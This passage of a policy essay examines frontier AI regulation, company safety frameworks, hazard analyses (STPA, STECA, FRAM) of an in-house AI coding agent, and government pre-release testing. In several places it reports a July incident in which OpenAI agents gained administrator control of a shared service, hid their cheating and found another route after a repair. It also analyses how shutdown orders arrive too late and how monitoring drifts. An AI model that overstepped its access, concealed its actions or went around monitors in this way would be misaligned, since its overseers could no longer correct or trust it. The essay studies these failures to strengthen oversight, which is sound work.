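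The June draft of the federal rules used the same $500 million test, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that this test exempted well-funded laboratories without revenue, and it welcomed the July bill for fixing this. Under the July bill, every frontier developer must report incidents and publish information about models it releases. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a framework and hire an auditor. "Very large" developers, about five companies, must also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

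This only partly fixes the problem, because a company must meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold to enter each higher tier. A laboratory with no revenue could spend $20 billion on a model and still not need a framework or an audit. Placing companies in a tier when they meet either threshold would close this gap. It would also cover large businesses that spend little on AI, but only those that had trained a frontier model.

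### Whether to regulate models, uses or companies

These details reflect an older disagreement over what the law should regulate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) argued for starting with the model, and the American laws still follow its outline. Its reasons were that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a model after release, and that a model can spread quickly once someone copies or steals it. All three problems are easiest to address before release. The paper suggested safety standards, registration and reporting, and possibly licences, and it gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of where a legal definition might begin.

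This argument is strongest for abilities that are part of the model itself. If a model can design a pathogen, every company that builds on it inherits the danger, and a few developers are easier to supervise than millions of users. But a regulator who studies only the model will misjudge abilities that come from the system around it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own assessment, and the risk would arise when someone let them work together.

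Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to the idea of a safe model altogether. The paper responds to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts surveyed the risks of general-purpose AI and concentrated on technical ways to reduce them. Dobbe's argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system. People can judge it only by looking at how the parts behave together in their surroundings.
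2. An AI system includes its users, operators and working procedures. The experts' report defines a system as models plus components such as interfaces and filters, which leaves those people out.
3. Training methods and filters make a model's outputs more reliable. Reliability is not enough for safety, because accurate facial recognition can serve persecution. It isn't always necessary either, because pilots can cope with a wrong weather forecast.
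4. Engineers must therefore begin with the safety needs of a particular setting and work down to what the model has to do. Without a setting, nobody can make a claim about safety.
5. A general-purpose model has no particular setting. It also suffers from what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. No physical limit stops engineers from making software more complicated, so the limit becomes what people can understand, and nobody fully understands these models.
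6. It follows that a model cannot be safe in isolation, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

The first three steps are ordinary system safety, and the loss of the Mars Polar Lander supports them. The fourth is right about certificates, because no test could support a regulator's claim that a model is safe for every purpose. Dobbe's own conclusion is milder than the slogan. On whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, Dobbe answers "in some ways, yes", and recommends that people in safety-critical work consider simpler models that engineers can analyse.

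The law may still need to cover the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the best argument for this, although they were not answering Dobbe. Some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, may arise in training. The people who later use the model usually can't detect or correct them, and may themselves be deceived. A hospital can design excellent procedures for using a model and still have no defence against a flaw that only the developer could have found.

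Regulating a part also doesn't require anyone to call it safe on its own. Aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft, and nobody takes an engine's certificate as proof that the aircraft will fly safely. Dobbe could answer that an engine's certificate states the conditions in which the engine may run, while nobody can list those conditions for a general-purpose model. That answer is strong for a model released to the public, but much weaker for one running on the developer's own premises. The July test had a known setting, staff and network, so OpenAI could have started from the hazards of that setting and worked down to the limits on its agents, as Dobbe recommends.

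Another option is to regulate uses of AI, as the AI Act does in its rules on high-risk applications such as hiring. This suits system safety because a particular use has an operator, a place and people at risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would cost more and achieve less at the frontier. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write impact assessments when AI affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. They argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that a firm might have needed an assessment to post a job advertisement on social media.

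That is a good argument against the Texas bill but a weaker one against rules for uses in general. A legislature could write rules for AI that controls power stations or prescribes drugs without covering job advertisements. The other, more serious objection is that legislators would have to predict the dangerous uses of a technology meant to do many things nobody planned, and that rules about use could not address a danger that arises before anyone uses the model.

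They propose regulating the company itself. A law might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. Its rules would cover all the company's risky activities, including some that involve no particular model, such as guarding valuable algorithms, watching for sabotage by employees, and keeping internal checks in place. They compare this to finance, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can examine products one at a time, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory.

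Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with Dobbe that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model. They conclude that the law should apply to the company that runs those processes, while Dobbe concludes that people should hesitate to use general-purpose models at all in critical settings. In the July incident, the company was the right one to regulate, because a rule about the model's properties would not have covered either of the failures. OpenAI had a monitor that it had not switched on for these tests, and its staff had an alert that never reached the right managers.

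A company-based law has weaknesses too. Companies might split themselves up to stay below the threshold, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious in such a small industry, and courts and regulators have long experience with such attempts. They are more worried that dangerous abilities will spread to cheap models that small groups can make, and they admit that they have no very good answer beyond strengthening society's defences. They argue that the law would still be needed for the leading companies, because some risks would remain specific to them.

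They address failures between companies less fully, such as those involving Irregular, the testing firm that Anthropic and Meta shared. A spending threshold of $1 billion would cover Anthropic and Meta but probably not Irregular. In the example of the three agents, it might cover every supplier but miss the buyer that put the chain together. Regulators would need to place some duty on whoever combines the parts, which is closer to regulating uses.

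The actual laws combine these approaches. A model's training computation determines whether a law applies, the company's size determines how heavy its duties are, and those duties extend to management and computer security. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this kind of design as a sensible intermediate step. The federal bill comes closest to their idea because it counts AI spending, but it would not cover a company that had never trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, however much the company spent.

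### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, has become one of the main tests of these laws. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

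In the United States, a model can count as a frontier model before anyone outside the company has used it. The federal bill would cover a developer that has trained such a model or started to. Illinois requires large developers' safety frameworks to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, and the federal bill would require the frameworks to describe how developers decide whether to use a model internally. California requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The federal bill would require them to send a similar summary to the Commerce Department.

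Most of this information comes from the company's own assessments, and it may come too late. OpenAI's June alert and the break-in at Hugging Face were only about two weeks apart, and a quarterly summary could easily have missed both. The summary would also have depended on what OpenAI's managers knew, and they knew too little at the time.

The public would learn even less, because developers don't have to publish their report on a new model until they deploy it, and the federal bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company could use a model for a year to write its software and train the model's successors without publishing the report. Lending the model to another organisation mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment either. That exception makes outside testing easier, which is valuable, but the known break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic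 took place during tests.

The revenue test creates another gap. Anthropic and OpenAI sell enough to qualify as large developers under any of the American thresholds, but a laboratory that kept every model to itself and had no sales would not. Under the federal bill, that laboratory would not have to publish a framework or send quarterly summaries. Without a release, it would not have to publish a report on its models either, so its main duty would be to report critical safety incidents.

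European law is less clear on internal use. Its duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the market. Under an explanatory passage in the AI Act, they should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's public chatbot might be essential to that product, but one used only for research might not be. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage in July, so it could argue that the European rules did not apply to that model.

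## Published safety frameworks and hazard analysis of the developer

When one of these laws applies to a large developer, it mainly requires the developer to publish a safety framework. Companies wrote such frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, when, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, language models were essentially chat interfaces.

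A framework combines a capability threshold, a test and a set of safeguards. The threshold is an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model gained it. The test shows whether a model has that ability, and if so, the safeguards have to be in place. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models with this ability, Anthropic promises to keep running programs that screen for dangerous requests, to exempt only trusted users from the screening, and to pay outsiders who find jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules). It also promises to guard the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

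In Leveson's terms, this is a control loop. The test provides the feedback, and the threshold sets the point at which managers must act. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. The admission is honest, because tests go out of date quickly, but the missing detail weakens the loop by letting the company decide what counts as crossing a threshold after it has seen the results.

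Crossing a threshold also has looser consequences than it used to. Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry list alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right about competition, but the control is weaker because crossing a threshold now requires progress on a list of projects instead of a stop, and Anthropic describes some of those projects as public goals, not hard commitments.

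### What the laws require in a framework

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and the internal governance used to implement it. The developer must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, a requirement that bears directly on the July break-in. The developer must comply with the framework it publishes.

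New York and Illinois require similar frameworks. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to write a framework that sets out tiers of risk, criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and who in the company is responsible for managing risk. Loss of control is one of the risks they must assess. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code's definition, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

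These laws let each company choose its own thresholds, so two developers can both comply while one tolerates much more risk than the other. Anthropic has also divided its commitments between the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* and a separate compliance framework, which deals with the legal definitions of catastrophic risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, California can check that Anthropic has described its approach to internal use, but can hold the company to few commitments about it.

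### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met one of the thresholds in its voluntary policy. The threshold is for automated research, meaning AI that replaces large teams of researchers or dramatically speeds up their work. Anthropic included it because faster AI research could very quickly bring on all the other dangers the policy addresses.

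The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that the company's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. Automation, rather than extra staff or computers, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

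Doubling has an exact meaning here. Suppose that in a normal year progress multiplies the effective computation behind a model by g. At double the rate, two years of progress fit into one, so the yearly gain is:

g × g = g²

In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would make the gain 81-fold. That standard is harder to meet than doubling researchers' output, because twice the effort may not bring twice the progress.

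Anthropic said that it based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the company's filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold.

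Acting on a forecast is sound practice in control terms, because safeguards that wait for a benchmark to show faster progress come too late for the research that produced it. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Even the evidence about past models is open to dispute, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

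In a report dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Most capability thresholds concern what one model can do, but this one also covers how fast an organisation of people, computers and models is progressing. In November, a check on the newest model alone would have found that the threshold had not been met.

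Under the policy, Anthropic now plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, and an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than its bounty programme's participants. None of these plans requires the company to slow down.

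Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The delay therefore began before Anthropic declared the threshold met. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one.

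The filing warns that as Claude speeds up the company's work, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people find them difficult to understand and control. This warning matters more for system safety than the threshold itself, and no test of Claude's abilities would reveal whether Anthropic had lost that visibility.

### How STPA works

Leveson's hazard analysis, STPA, looks for this sort of condition. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but do not describe any systematic way of finding hazards.

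Suppose a company lets an AI agent tidy up its customer database. An STPA would go as follows:

1. The analysts list the losses, such as the permanent disappearance of customers' records.
2. They identify the hazards. The agent is in a hazardous state if it has permission to delete records when no usable backup exists. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint: the agent must never have that permission without a usable backup.
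3. They draw the control structure. A manager grants and withdraws the permission, the agent changes the records, and the backup software sends the manager a report every night.
4. They take each order in turn and check it for Leveson's four kinds of unsafe control action. Here, the manager might leave the permission in place after the job is finished.
5. They write loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action could come about. Perhaps the nightly report confirms that the backup ran but not that anyone could restore the data from it, so the manager thinks the permission is harmless.

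In this example nobody disobeys an instruction and no software malfunctions. The remedy is to have the backup software try to restore a few records each night and report the result. Engineers who tested only the agent would have had no reason to suggest this check.

Analysts record which hazards and losses each unsafe action could lead to, so they can address the worst losses first. Mylius uses this to answer the complaint that STPA is too slow for a fast-moving industry. The best evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. Google reported that it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if engineers had known at the start about the defects the two found. That is a small amount of work for the benefit, but Google was judging its own project in hindsight, and online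 services differ greatly from an AI model that may resist oversight.

Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, and that companies could reuse much of an analysis for other models and threats. Mylius recommends that a company start with one or two people and one threat, and record the costs and any hazards its existing methods had missed.

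### A study of an AI coding agent inside a developer

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a developer that lets an AI agent write and change its own software. They chose this setting because such an agent may be able to affect the company's infrastructure and even the training and testing of its successors. They modeled a generic developer, based on the laws and on what companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published, so the findings do not describe any one company.

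They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a company with a working stop button has still lost control if nobody can press it soon enough.

They considered several older techniques but did not use them. Fault trees, for example, trace an accident back to broken parts, so they miss hazards that arise when working parts interact. Models that multiply the probabilities of successive steps need an agreed list of steps and a history of past cases, neither of which exists for catastrophic loss of control.

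The imaginary company restricts access to sensitive files, runs at least some agents in sandboxes, and monitors their work automatically. A person normally reviews an agent's code before it enters the shared codebase, and employees can report strange behaviour to a team that investigates it. The researchers wanted to know which serious risks would remain with these safeguards in place.

### Duties with no named owner

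They first applied STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) to the published record. Engineers use STECA when a system is still mostly a description. They check a "concept of operations", a document that sets out who will control what, to see whether each control loop is complete, someone holds each safety responsibility, and the controllers coordinate.

AI developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. Where these sources did not name a controller or feedback channel, the researchers recorded a gap rather than guessing. They then looked for evidence in research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as met, violated or unknown.

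They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The companies' documents were fairly detailed about daily enforcement, such as access controls, monitoring and code review, but much less so about who sets policy and who can change course. Four duties had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the agent may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
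- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to a weaker but more trusted one, when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

A related gap is that the documents describe automated safeguards, such as access controls, lists of permitted commands, security tests and sandboxes, but not who writes the rules each one enforces. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so a hundred small exceptions to these rules could each pass review and together give the agent far more access than anyone intended.

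Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance of power. A senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart with authority to reduce deployment. They overstate this slightly, because their own table of controls lists restricting the scope of deployment among the same officer's general decisions. The actual gap is narrower but still important, since nobody is named who can pull back a model already in use when something seems wrong.

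Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in public documents does not prove a gap inside the company. The July incident suggests that at least one internal gap existed, since OpenAI has been writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The public documents don't name the people who hold these duties, but signatories of the European Code have agreed to define responsibility for managing risk, which gives the Commission grounds to ask who they are.

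### A shutdown order that comes too late

In their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses and eight hazards from the developer's point of view. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match the actual abilities or independence of the model in use. They linked this hazard to all six losses, but focused on the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure.

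They derived three constraints from this hazard. The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities. If they fall behind, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what they can handle. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did in the meantime, repair the damage, and keep the model off until it has validated the safeguards against the abilities the model showed. OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July would have broken this last constraint, because staff had closed only the routes they knew of.

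The control structure has three controllers above the codebase. A safety and security team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers give the agent tasks and permissions, and the agent, which is both controlled and a controller, writes code and runs commands. The researchers examined seven kinds of order in this structure and listed 22 unsafe control actions. In one, the safety team orders the agent's shutdown too late, after the agent has produced harmful output.

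Two of the loss scenarios explain how this could happen. In one, the safety team recognises the danger, but the company's procedure for approving a shutdown takes so long that the order no longer helps. In the other, the warning exists but sits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team. Both come down to a comparison of times:

detection time + decision time + time to carry out the order < time until harm

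According to public sources, human review begins about 30 minutes after an agent's interaction ends. Suppose that approving a shutdown takes another 20 minutes and the shutdown itself is immediate, so the company needs 50 minutes to stop the agent. If the agent hands finished code to an engineer who installs it an hour later, staff can stop a harmful change 10 minutes before it is installed. If the company then upgrades to an agent that can test and install its own code within 10 minutes, the shutdown comes at least 40 minutes after the change is installed.

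In this example, the monitor, the staff and the approval procedure all work as specified, and a more accurate monitor would not help. The company could hold the agent's changes until the review is finished, slow the agent down, or let the person on duty stop it before asking for approval. Each remedy would reduce the speed that made the new agent attractive, which is a reason to analyze the hazard before the upgrade.

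On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had the warning and two weeks to act on it, so the comparison of times does not explain what happened. The study also has scenarios for such a case, in which a controller sees the behaviour accurately but does not count it as a threat, lacks the expertise to recognise the problem, or assumes that someone else is dealing with it. An AI model drafted about 250 scenarios, the researchers checked them, and a separate instance of the same model grouped them into about 30 general types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this could skew the selection, and treat the result as a set of candidates, not a complete list.

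### Safeguards that weaken together

FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is a way to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a bad outcome, even when the controls work as designed. Analysts divide the work into functions, such as writing or reviewing code. For each function, they describe what starts it, what it produces, what it needs, what regulates it and when it must happen. They then trace how variation in one function affects the others, and they call the combined effect of several small variations that coincide "resonance".

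Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. A developer sets the task, the agent writes the code, reviewers and automatic checks decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring system examines the agent's session. One group supplies the computers and another sets the policies. A change in policy can affect the developer's standards, the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the monitor's alert levels all at once.

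The study's most important pattern is "correlated control drift". Over weeks and months, exceptions to permissions accumulate, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows, and nobody updates the agent's instructions after a new model arrives. Each decision is reasonable at the time, but they all reduce the margin of safety, and they all respond to the same pressures, such as productivity, tiredness with false alarms and growing trust in the agent. Layers meant to catch one another's mistakes begin to let the same problems through. This is a common-cause failure, like the battery fault that also cut power to the aircraft's smoke-clearing system, except that it happens gradually and no alarm marks its start.

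The other three patterns are narrower. When a company replaces its model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Code, tests and documentation written by the agent gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work, so its systematic errors can start to look normal. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation alongside its code, which encourages them to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of assessing the code independently. Giving reviewers more time would not solve this, because careful reviewers are influenced too.

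The researchers discarded two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. The remaining four are more credible because the method did not confirm every suspicion.

### Objections to the methods

All three methods depend on judgement, so another team could draw the company's boundary elsewhere, choose different losses and identify different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this but reply that the methods are meant to make such judgements open to inspection rather than remove them. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it does not justify any particular list of hazards. A company could test its list by having two teams analyse the same agent separately and comparing the results.

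The choice of losses matters more than the study suggests. The six losses include harm to the company's reputation, revenue and legal standing, but not direct harm to anyone outside it. By this list, the break-in at Hugging Face would count mainly as a legal and public relations problem for OpenAI. Carlucci and colleagues argue that losses to society belong in a separate, higher-level analysis, and that mixing the two would make the results too vague to act on. But a regulator would need that higher-level analysis, and a developer's own study does not ensure that anyone carries it out.

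Another objection is that the findings come without probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because estimates based on public documents would look more precise than they are. They leave the ranking to people with access to a company's incident records. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Both points are reasonable, but a safety team still has to decide which of 250 scenarios to work on first. Mylius's advice to start from the worst losses helps, but the team still wouldn't know whether a severe scenario is likely enough to justify slowing down every engineer in the company.

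Relying on public documents limits FRAM more than STECA. STECA analyses what companies have written, which is what Carlucci and colleagues examined. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the team had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. They say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards or patterns occurs in practice. Drift is a plausible prediction, but only the developers have the records that could show whether it is happening.

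FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid detection would violate this assumption, and reply that none of their four patterns requires such an agent. They are right, so the patterns are useful even to people who doubt that models scheme. But OpenAI's agents did try to hide their cheating in July, so a company that relied on FRAM alone would have overlooked part of the best-documented case. STPA is better suited to such behaviour because its analysts can treat the agent as a controller with its own aims. In one of the study's scenarios, a blocked agent finds another path, as happened after OpenAI's July repair.

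Barrett and colleagues used STPA to classify the causes of lost control, but they restricted their work to a simple control structure and did not fully address systems with several agents or systems that modify their own training. The July incident involved about 1,200 agents on a shared message board, and Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that speeds up the development of its successors, so the published analyses are least developed for the systems that now most need them. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether their framework could apply to an AI whose general abilities match or exceed those of people.

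Carlucci and colleagues also correctly point out that testing a model would have produced none of their findings, but model tests aren't expected to reveal things like who writes a quarterly summary. A harder comparison would be whether STPA finds more than experienced managers would if they spent the same number of hours reviewing the company's procedures without it. Neither Carlucci and colleagues nor Mylius tried this, and Mylius concedes that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The case for using STPA rather than no systematic method is therefore much stronger than the case for choosing it over other systematic methods.

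### Operating figures as well as documents

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that a more detailed framework could fill most of the gaps that STECA and STPA revealed, because a company can write down who is responsible for a duty and what information that person receives. A document cannot show drift, so they propose that regulators consider requiring developers to disclose operating figures at regular intervals, which current AI laws generally do not require.

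| Operating figure | What a change in it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of agent activity that monitoring covers | Teams or tools that have moved outside the monitored systems |
| Time from alert to intervention | Shutdown orders that would arrive too late |
| Amount of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity, and the quality of a sample of reviews | Reviewers who approve code without examining it properly |
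| Number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules | Temporary access that has become permanent |

Some of these figures could help an attacker, so under the proposal the public would see only totals or redacted figures, while a designated auditor, such as a government AI safety institute, would see the full data in confidence.

The proposal suits the way safeguards decay, and most of the figures should be easy to collect, since a company that logs its agents' work already has much of the data. But regulators would have to define the figures carefully. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced the alert to its source and decided that the test could continue, so the response time would have looked excellent. The time to intervention would have been about a week if the pause in early July counts, or about three weeks if only the 19 July order to stop the tests counts. A company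 could also shorten its average by setting its monitors to raise fewer alerts, so an auditor would need to see the number of alerts and the rules for raising them along with the times.

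## Testing models before release, and safety cases

Before a model is released, most of what anyone knows about it comes from evaluations, which measure what it can do and how well its protections work. Developers compare the results with the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, and some governments run their own tests.

### From a test result to a release

Testers first have to decide which version of the model to test. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but that Fable is for the general public, while Mythos lacks some of the safeguards. Testing Fable shows how well the safeguards work, while testing Mythos comes closer to showing what a user could do after getting past them.

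According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), developers typically test models with a combination of benchmarks, red teaming (in which experts attack the model to find its weaknesses), trials in realistic but controlled conditions, and studies of long-term effects. The long-term studies cannot finish before a release.

DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with the US government, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. They usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. These results are useful, but no American law specifies what score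 should stop a model from being released.

The last step is deciding how to release the model, and this decision can depend only loosely on the tests, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours for testing, equivalent to running one GPU for about 80 years. Outside experts also examined the model. OpenAI concluded that it did not cross the company's highest-risk threshold for cyberattacks, and would have preferred a normal launch. White House officials instead asked for a gradual one, beginning with about 20 business customers whom the government would approve. They were worried about what hackers or hostile governments might do with the model, and were not responding to a new test result.

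OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June, while agents in one of its internal tests were gaining administrator control of a shared service. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, took part in the incident that followed. The government was deciding which outsiders could have the model, but what was happening in OpenAI's internal test was a more urgent problem.

### Whether a government can delay a release

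The main American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May, the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

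CAISI has few resources for this work. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so a hospital considering a model cannot consult them. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will politicise the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

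A separate federal scheme began with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. A developer may ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government can choose together. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence or approval.

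The scheme gives the government early feedback, but only about some hazards. A model that could help someone make a virus would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The 30 days lead up to a planned release, so a model that stays inside the company may never enter the scheme.

Outsiders cannot tell how the scheme works in practice. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since developers can train models on any that leak, but it could still publish its deadlines and say who makes each decision.

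A White House official has denied that the government approves or rejects releases and said that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which cites CNBC. The order does leave those decisions to companies, but OpenAI had reasons to agree to a request. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive testing was "not a bad idea", but objected to the government choosing his customers.

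Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on cooperation, because it tests models before release under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that these models include Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In September, however, the institute wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined to submit a model twice within a month. The White House had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but it withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute can therefore lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington, however good its tests are.

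European Union law requires companies to test models with systemic risk, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, but they judge the test results by their own criteria and do not need the office's approval before releasing the model.

| Who tests | Basis | Can it delay a release? |
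|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Agreements with developers | No |
| US scheme under the June order | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Not by law, but a request from officials delayed GPT-5.6's full launch |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | No |
| Developers under the EU's Act and Code | Legal duty to test, with a voluntary code on how to do it | Only if the developer judges the risk unacceptable, though fines may follow if it breaks the rules |
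| Developers under their own frameworks | Company policy | Yes |

The developer has the clearest power to delay a model's release. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he could extend the current delay to the company's next model if he is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Compulsory evaluations before release are still only proposals in Congress, as Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November.

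### What a test of the model leaves out

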